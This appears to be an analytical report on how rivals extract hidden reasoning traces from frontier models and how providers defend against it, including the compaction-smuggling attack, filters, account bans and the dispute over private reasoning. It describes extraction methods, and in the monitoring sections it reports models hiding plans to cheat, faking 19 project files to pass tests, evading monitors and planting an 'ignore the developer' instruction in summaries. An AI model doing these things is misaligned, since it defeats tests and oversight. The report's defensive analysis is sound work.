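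These restrictions can't stop a model from revealing its trace in conversation, so providers also rely on refusals and filters. OpenAI trains its models on past successful attacks, and also trains them to keep answering ordinary requests for an explanation. For example, if a customer asks how a model found that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, a good reply gives Euclid's algorithm but leaves out the digit sums the model tried first.

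OpenAI's filters scan both requests and outputs, including the values a model passes to a customer's software when it calls a tool. EchoCoT got models to copy their traces into those values. In September, Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had begun to hold back streamed text that might expose reasoning. Customers normally receive text as the model writes it, so a filter that checks whole passages has to delay it.

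Scanning everything can be expensive. In earlier work on jailbreaks, Anthropic found that a classifier that read both sides of a conversation cut successful attempts by more than half but needed 50% more computing. Anthropic then added a cheap classifier that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the expensive one. Its filter against extraction also has two stages. Suppose the cheap stage adds 2% to the computing bill and flags 5% of requests, and the expensive stage adds 50% for each request it examines. The total is

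*2% + 5% × 50% = 4.5%*.

If the compute-intensive stage then wrongly flags one in 50 of the innocent requests that reach it, the filter blocks about 0.1% of all innocent requests.

Anthropic reports that its filter has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. This is low for someone asking a single question, but an agent may make hundreds of requests in one job. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a job with 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block. But errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so that most customers never see one and a few see many. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated probing expensive, so customers blocked by mistake may have to pay too.

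Withholding token counts would remove an easy way for an attacker to recognise a good copy. However, Qu and colleagues evaluated defences against EchoCoT and found that removing such signals is not enough. Their other results suggest this is partly because an attacker needs feedback mainly while searching for a method, as the attack's final wording also worked on new questions. An attacker could also do some of that searching on an open model, or use response times instead of token counts.

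### Closing accounts

The defences above work on individual requests or conversations, while account closures target whole campaigns. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands in total, in some cases less than two hours after an operation began. It also limits suspicious customers' usage, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

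The faster a provider closes accounts, the more of them a distiller needs. On the busiest day of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, each account averaged more than 800 exchanges. At that rate, an account closed after two hours would have made about 70, so a distiller who wanted 10,000 exchanges would need roughly 140 accounts. That is a nuisance, but proxy services control thousands of accounts. Closures are more effective if the provider can also recognise the replacement accounts, so both companies look for links between accounts.

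Anthropic says it has turned away business amounting to trillions of tokens. Resellers also bear some of the burden, because OpenAI's new usage policies, in force since 20 November, require prior approval for services that connect other people directly to its models. The policies also explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by someone who isn't training a model.

The newsletter weijinresearch points out that an attacker who only wants to read other people's published blocks never sends a request to the frontier model, so monitoring that model would probably miss the extraction. Barring weaker models from reading the blocks is a better defence in this case.

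### The August fixes and the compaction flaw

In *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, Becker (2026) describes how Xint's researchers confirmed that the replay attack no longer worked on OpenAI's models, then got around the fix using a feature called compaction.

OpenAI's August fix prevented models from reading reasoning blocks produced by a different model, but it did not cover compaction, which shortens a long conversation while keeping what the model needs to continue. Compaction requires a model to read the hidden reasoning, and the fix did not apply because this was the same model that had produced it. Customers could influence what the model kept, and Xint got it to preserve the reasoning itself. OpenAI returns the compacted conversation to the customer in encrypted form, much like a reasoning block, but the customer could still send it to older models, which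 readily repeated its contents.

The method worked at every level of reasoning effort that Xint tried. In Becker's example, GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning had 405 tokens and the recovered output had 609. The extra length probably comes from the format Xint requested, but it means that comparing lengths can't confirm that the output is a copy. The wording is better evidence, because it has the same clipped style as other transcripts from GPT models. The compaction step also wasn't given the original problem, so it could not easily have solved it afresh.

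OpenAI confirmed the flaw and deployed a fix on 23 October, at least seven weeks after Xint found it. Xint published its account three days later. OpenAI had acknowledged on 30 September that researchers had found real weaknesses involving compaction. If it was referring to Xint's discovery, the flaw stayed open for more than three weeks after that. Xint received a $6,000 bounty, but a distiller might have paid much more for the method, since transcribing 1.2 million traces would cost about $86,000 at the prices discussed earlier.

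OpenAI has not disclosed how the fix works, so outsiders can't tell whether it blocks only this route or similar ones too. Any feature that decrypts reasoning and lets the customer influence what happens next could have the same problem. Compaction has also become harder to avoid, because under GPT-6.2's stricter rules, developers who shorten a conversation by hand lose the reasoning that follows the edit, which OpenAI's compaction would keep.

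### OpenAI's before-and-after test

On 20 November, three days after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published the results of an internal test. The table gives the average attack success rates and the number of successes to expect from 16,000 independent attempts, which is how many requests OpenAI counted on the two busiest days of the July campaign.

| Reasoning that the attack sought | Model and safeguards | Success rate | Expected successes in 16,000 attempts |
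| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From an earlier prompt | GPT-6 Astra, original | 54.0% | 8,640 |
| From an earlier prompt | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated | 0.2% | 32 |
| From the current prompt | GPT-6 Astra, original | 22.9% | 3,664 |
| From the current prompt | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated | 0.9% | 144 |

The attackers were six AI models that adapted their approach to the target's responses, which makes the test much harder to pass than one with a fixed list of known attacks. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that the test was black-box, so the attackers had only the information an outside customer would have.

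OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the August fixes, yet the attackers initially recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt more than half the time. The fixes had blocked one extraction method but had not made the next model hard to attack.

With the new safeguards, reasoning from the current prompt is easier to extract than reasoning from an earlier one, whereas it used to be harder. This is probably because binding and restrictions on other models mostly protect earlier reasoning, leaving refusals and filters to protect current reasoning.

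The percentages are hard to interpret precisely because the press reports, including the detailed one from 日本時事新聞, don't explain what counted as a successful extraction. The definition can matter a great deal, as the gap between EchoCoT's results on its two criteria showed. If OpenAI counted only nearly exact copies, the test would have excluded good paraphrases, which would still be useful to a rival. If it counted any leaked passage, the test could have included leaks too small to be useful for distillation.

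The test may also have missed redirection, which worked on GPT-6 Astra in Luo and colleagues' experiments. An attack that produces no protected trace to recover might not have counted as a success, even though a rival could train on its output.

OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards between the two measurements, so the test can't show how much each contributed. Running the same attacks on GPT-6 Astra with the new safeguards would help separate the two effects, and OpenAI has begun to apply some of those safeguards to that model. OpenAI's document also omits how often the safeguards block legitimate requests. This is a serious gap because a filter that blocked every request would reduce the attack success rate to zero.

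### From a test to a campaign

The expected numbers in the table are the attempts multiplied by the success rate. Rounding alone makes the 32 uncertain, because a published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which would give 24 to 40 successes. More importantly, a real campaign's attempts are not independent draws from OpenAI's test.

An average success rate of 0.2% could mean that every attack has a one in 500 chance of working, or that one attack in 500 always works and the others never do. In the second case, a company that tried 12,000 techniques, as the unnamed one in Anthropic's report did, would find 24 reliable methods and could extract a trace with nearly every request until the provider noticed. The average also combines six attackers with different results, and a distiller would copy the best of them.

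But a real campaign also faces obstacles that a test may leave out, especially account closures. Thousands of failed attempts are conspicuous, and each one may cost money. Suppose an attempt costs seven cents, about what Zhang and colleagues' figures imply for transcribing one trace. The cost of each success is

*cost per trace = cost per attempt / success rate*.

A trace costs about 13 cents at a success rate of 54%, $7.80 at 0.9% and $35 at 0.2%. A distiller would choose the current-prompt attack, which succeeds 0.9% of the time, and pay about $78,000 for 10,000 traces, enough to train a small student in the experiments described earlier. Collecting 1.2 million traces would cost about $9.3 million and take 133 million attempts, fewer than the 151 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A very large company could conceivably afford this if it could keep enough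 accounts open, but most others would give up or use visible text.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic measures the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract on its platform. This measure is closer to the real risk than a laboratory test, but it isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. The number can fall because attacks fail more often, Anthropic closes accounts sooner, or distillers move to another company's models.

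Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. Suppose it used to detect 80% of extracted tokens but now detects only 40%, because attackers have learned to hide better. If detected tokens fell by 90%, total extracted tokens would have fallen by only 80%. Anthropic may well detect a larger share than it used to, in which case the true fall would be larger than the measured one.

Even if the 90% figure is accurate, a distiller who used to collect a million traces would still get 100,000. A 99% reduction would still leave 10,000. Anthropic considers its safeguards "roughly as robust" as the ones that keep Claude from helping with bioweapons, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. But KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system.

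Some outside evidence supports Anthropic. Its two-stage filter covers Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Luo and colleagues' redirection method failed on three Claude models, all covered by the filter, and worked on two that are not, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Better refusal training in the newer models could also explain this, and one published method is a weaker test than a determined company trying thousands. The results do suggest that Anthropic's older models remain useful to a distiller who doesn't need the best teacher.

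Outsiders have confirmed only that the replay attack no longer works on Google's models, which doesn't show whether a different method would work.

Models offered through other companies may also be less well protected. After the July campaign, OpenAI said it still needed to extend the same protections it uses on its own services to the versions of its models hosted by partners. A distiller can choose the least protected service that offers a model, so the success rate on OpenAI's own API may understate how often extraction can succeed elsewhere.

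Even perfect protection would deny a rival only the value that exact traces add over visible text. 日本時事新聞 reports scores from OpenAI's study of hacking skills. After reinforcement learning and with the largest budget (about 520,000 weighted tokens), student models trained on exact traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, while those trained on visible text scored 26.2%. On SEC-bench Pro, another security test, the scores were 38.4% and 30.6%. But with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the students trained on visible text scored higher on ExploitBench, at 18.0% to 13.6%.

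## The dispute over whether reasoning should be hidden

Providers now argue prominently that a rival who copies a model can get its dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and OpenAI's results on hacking skills support this. Critics of hiding reasoning mostly don't deny it. Some see nothing wrong with copying, and others think the public and paying customers lose too much when they can't see how a model reasons.

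### Copied abilities without safeguards

A model's safeguards include training to refuse certain requests and filters on the provider's servers. A rival who collects the model's answers to harmless programming questions gets neither, because there was nothing to refuse or block. The Frontier Model Forum has raised this problem for hacking skills, and OpenAI also raises it for biology, where a model that helps with research could help someone make a pathogen.

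The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, which Moonshot allegedly trained on Claude's outputs. The model helped with attacks without objecting. The table gives the results reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | Average ExploitBench score | Tasks with full control of the target | Average progress in a 32-step network attack |
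| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 steps |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 steps |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 steps |

The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, so a criminal has to choose between a strong model that may refuse and a weaker one that won't. K3 is good enough to choose for some attacks. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the simulated network.

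But K3 lacks effective safeguards because Moonshot didn't give it any, and it would lack them even if it had learned nothing from Claude. Because K3's weights are open, its users could also try to remove any safeguards it had. Copying makes such a model more dangerous only by making it more capable. In OpenAI's study, exact traces raised a student's ExploitBench score by about ten points at most. Hiding the traces can prevent only that gain, since a rival still has the visible text.

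Hiding the reasoning also leaves most methods of distillation untouched. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four. A rival can extract the teacher model's reasoning, or have the teacher write new training examples, clean up existing data, or grade the student model's work. Only the first requires the teacher's own trace. For example, a rival could ask Claude to correct a student model's reasoning about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the corrections would be useful even if Claude's trace stayed secret. The Frontier Model Forum also describes this method, and acknowledges that people use such methods for benign reasons, which makes abuse hard to detect.

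### Whether copying is wrong

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the most prominent defence of distillation on 10 August, in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that all AI models derive from human knowledge and that open-source AI depends on models learning from one another. He wants to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe", and thinks the US can't lead in AI if it restricts such learning.

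Zuckerberg's principle fits visible answers much better than hidden reasoning. A customer can observe an answer and a summary, so on his view a company may train on them, and presumably on reasoning it reconstructs from them. Nobody outside the provider can observe a hidden trace without first getting a model to reveal it. The principle also doesn't oblige a company to make its reasoning observable, so someone could accept Zuckerberg's view of distillation and still think OpenAI is entitled to hide its traces.

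Meta would benefit from looser rules. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that the company has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead incredibly valuable and supports export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories, but those laboratories would catch up faster if they could freely learn from American models. He may think that American open-source developers would gain more, since he says they face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones do. He does not estimate either effect.

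Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba are reportedly* points out. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged that the Chinese campaigns breached their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. A contract is weak protection against a company that opens accounts under false names from another country, and may be weaker still against one that buys logs of other people's conversations. A provider can hide its traces without needing a court to enforce anything, which is a practical reason for secrecy whether or not distillation is wrong.

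Critics can also accuse the providers of hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) raises the argument that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves trained on pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for Inkling. (Inkling was the control in the test for signs of Claude in K3, so this might help explain why Inkling's and K3's answers were so similar to begin with.) These examples weaken the claim that distillation is theft, but they don't affect the safety argument, because a copied model with hacking skills is equally dangerous however the original model was trained.

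### Private reasoning and monitoring

The safety case for hiding reasoning, which has little to do with rivals, starts from OpenAI's finding that a model penalised for stating its plans to cheat learns to conceal them. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes one example of cheating, in which a model that had to work around a data analysis library built an empty imitation of it and replaced 19 project files with fakes until the tests passed. A provider that wants to catch such behaviour should not train the model to change what it writes in its trace, and OpenAI has argued that this is easier if customers never see the trace.

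The last step is the doubtful one, because publishing the trace doesn't force a company to train it. OpenAI publishes the full traces of its open-weight models, and Anthropic showed customers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking without polishing it first. A company could still train the trace by accident. If customers rate answers after reading the reasoning, and the company uses those ratings as a reward in training, some customers will give low ratings because of an honest but alarming thought, and the model will learn not to write such thoughts down. This is conjecture, and a careful company could exclude those ratings, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both made similar mistakes.

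Traces can also contain dangerous information. Panfilov and colleagues criticise hiding traces on other grounds, but they think it may be beneficial for a model to consider harmful information privately without passing it on. This is a reason to withhold some passages, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not necessarily the whole trace.

Panfilov and colleagues think that, commercial concerns aside, it would be safer to let users read the unredacted reasoning. Oversight now depends on a small group of safety researchers, and the much larger number of users might notice things those researchers miss. Panfilov and colleagues call this "pluralistic monitoring". Their findings are some evidence for the idea, since they had to extract the reasoning to learn that summaries can misdescribe it.

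Providers can reply that automated monitoring covers far more text than volunteers would read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, says the company monitors all the work the model does with tools for customers, which takes significant computing power. Google's Kilpatrick said very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. But if one user in 10,000 read them carefully, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still get 10,000 careful readings daily. Those readers would know what they had asked for, and they wouldn't share the company's interest in finding nothing wrong.

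As a compromise, Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider eventually unlocking the reasoning of older models. This would probably do providers little harm. The British institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so a rival could learn about as much from a current open model as from a year-old closed one. It would also do less for safety than unlocking current models. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that trend continues, the public would be checking older models, which need it less than the current ones.

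### Whether extraction changes the reasoning itself

Fear of extraction would undermine the safety case if it led providers to make the traces themselves shorter or less informative. The clearest documented pressure to do so comes from the US government. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the September advisory suggests that providers limit the depth of reasoning for suspected distillers, vary the reasoning that leads to correct answers, or make the style inconsistent. It also suggests moving suspects to a less capable model without telling them.

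The advisory recommends these measures only for suspects, but many suspects could be innocent. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag

*100 × 90% = 90 distillers and 99,900 × 0.5% ≈ 500 innocent customers*.

About 85% of the customers who get worse reasoning would have done nothing wrong. They would also struggle to find out what had happened, because they can't see the reasoning.

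Other methods of altering traces differ in whether they leave the provider an unaltered trace to monitor. Antidistillation sampling changes the words a model chooses as it reasons, so the provider's monitor has to read the altered text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead modifies traces after the teacher model has written them, to make them worse training data and to add a watermark that could identify a student model trained on them. A provider could rewrite the version that customers see and keep the original for its monitor.

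Green's suggestion would change the original reasoning trace. After showing in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that the amount of reasoning can reveal a secret, he writes that models may need to apply a policy check before they reason about a subject at all. He sees this as difficult in practice because the check itself often requires reasoning. His suggestion might also make monitoring harder, since a model that learns to keep some subjects out of its trace could leave out something a monitor needs.

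GPT-6 Astra's traces have changed in a way that fits these worries. Luo and colleagues found them terse, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI doesn't attribute any of this to its defences against extraction, and it calls preserving the monitorability of traces a core goal of its research. Short reasoning is also cheaper, so companies have reason to encourage it even if nobody is trying to steal it. The documents show that fear of extraction gives providers a motive to make traces less informative, and that government agencies have recommended something close to it, but not that any provider has done it to a model's original reasoning.

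### What customers lose

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues on customers' behalf that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He concedes that reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong and may let someone stop it before it does damage.

Customers pay for reasoning they can't read, which makes up 63% of the billed tokens in the sample response from Google's guide. That alone is a weak argument for showing it to them, because most people buy reasoning to improve the answer and know when they buy it that they will get only a summary.

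The need for records is more serious. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete test accounts and it deletes real ones. The log will show the deletion, but the trace might also show whether the agent misread a column heading or noticed the accounts were in use and deleted them anyway. The company would fix these two problems very differently, and it can't rely on a summary to distinguish them because some summaries badly misdescribe the reasoning. OpenAI's research on how much misbehaviour traces reveal is equally good evidence that providers should monitor traces and that customers are worse off without them.

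A provider can do some of this monitoring for the customer, but it won't know which accounts the customer meant. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* mentions another case that customers might be unable to check. While training an unreleased model, OpenAI found that the model had, on rare occasions, written unauthorised instructions into the summaries it made when compacting a conversation. One was to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI could read those summaries, but it encrypts the compacted conversations it gives customers.

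There may be a middle option between the full trace and a brief summary. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes that a small model rewrite the trace by removing the reasoning model's self-talk and reordering its intermediate conclusions. For the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the result might read: "The answer is 21, which is 3 × 7. Dividing both numbers by 3 leaves 357 and 154, which share a factor of 7. Euclid's algorithm gives the same answer." A customer would learn about the factoring, which the summary left out.

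The paper reports that such rewriting consistently disrupted distillation into students of different sizes. A rival could try to undo it, though, since Zhang and colleagues' method already turns tidy text into reasoning with hesitations. Reinforcement learning might also repair some of the damage to the student, as it did for one of the two students in the experiments on poisoned traces. The rewriting also removes the hesitations from what customers see, and those may be the most useful part of the trace for working out why an agent made a mistake.

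### How providers' view of the risk changed

In May 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treated Green's report on replay as a serious problem. Green didn't consider his finding dramatic either, and wrote that nobody would win a huge bug bounty for it. By August Anthropic was taking the issue more seriously. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman told Wired, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express, that the company had begun building "short-term mitigations" for replay. He also stressed that the researchers hadn't got into Anthropic's infrastructure or recovered its encryption keys. In November OpenAI said that its updated safeguards against distillation "align more closely" with the ones it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

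In that comparison, OpenAI was describing a combination of adversarial testing, training, classifiers, API restrictions and account investigations. It did not say that a stolen trace is as dangerous as instructions for making a pathogen.

The companies were judging different attacks, which explains part of the change. In May an outsider could replay a block but couldn't reliably read it. By July Panfilov and colleagues could read blocks in bulk, and thousands of accounts were trying to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI also saw the pace of distillation campaigns on its platform increase considerably over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable.

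The models had also become more dangerous to copy. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Even so, the launch document's list of the most important facts about Astra's safety doesn't mention extraction or distillation, and OpenAI's later test showed that the model's original safeguards against extraction were weak. OpenAI's public emphasis seems to have changed mainly between September and November. Its study of hacking skills may have contributed by giving the company a measured effect to worry about.

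The $6,000 that OpenAI paid for the compaction flaw in October is only weak evidence of how serious it thought the flaw was, because companies often set bounties by the type of bug. The amount does look small for a weakness in such important safeguards. Xint argued that the flaw made it possible to distill OpenAI's best models at scale, though Xint didn't train a model to prove it.

Self-interest could also explain the change in tone. A company that describes copying as a threat to national security can ask the government for help against its competitors, and Tom's Hardware notes that US developers are doing so. The new restrictions inconvenience paying customers, so the companies evidently do want to stop extraction, but they would want that for commercial reasons even if it didn't threaten national security.

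### Laws and policy proposals

The main US proposals of 2026 deal with distillation in general. As CNAS describes them, neither the White House memo of 23 April nor the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act distinguishes hidden reasoning from a model's other outputs. In the memo, the White House promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign offenders accountable. The act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously on 22 April, would direct the government to identify, punish and deter "model extraction attacks" by foreign "entities of concern".

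The bill targets the theft of a model's abilities. Its quoted wording doesn't obviously cover someone who transcribes a published reasoning block to get a stranger's password, or an American company that extracts reasoning from a competitor. Other laws may cover the first case, since using a stolen password is usually a crime.

OpenAI has called for more coordination among developers, the companies that host their models, and governments. Such coordination could conflict with customers' privacy, because detecting extraction usually involves looking at what customers send and receive. CNAS gives the example of Amazon Web Services, which hosts models from several developers and promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the models' outputs with those developers. The promise protects ordinary businesses, but makes it harder for a developer to notice when someone is distilling its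 model through Amazon.

The September advisory comes closer to a policy on reasoning, encouraging providers to give suspected distillers less of the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues want more openness. At a minimum, they say, providers could tell users when personal information has entered the hidden reasoning and explain exactly how the encryption protects it. Telling users seems fairly easy. A provider could scan each trace for passwords, keys and personal details, and attach a readable warning to any encrypted block that contains them. Developers would then know which blocks to delete before posting a log, and a rival would learn almost nothing from the warnings about how the model reasons.
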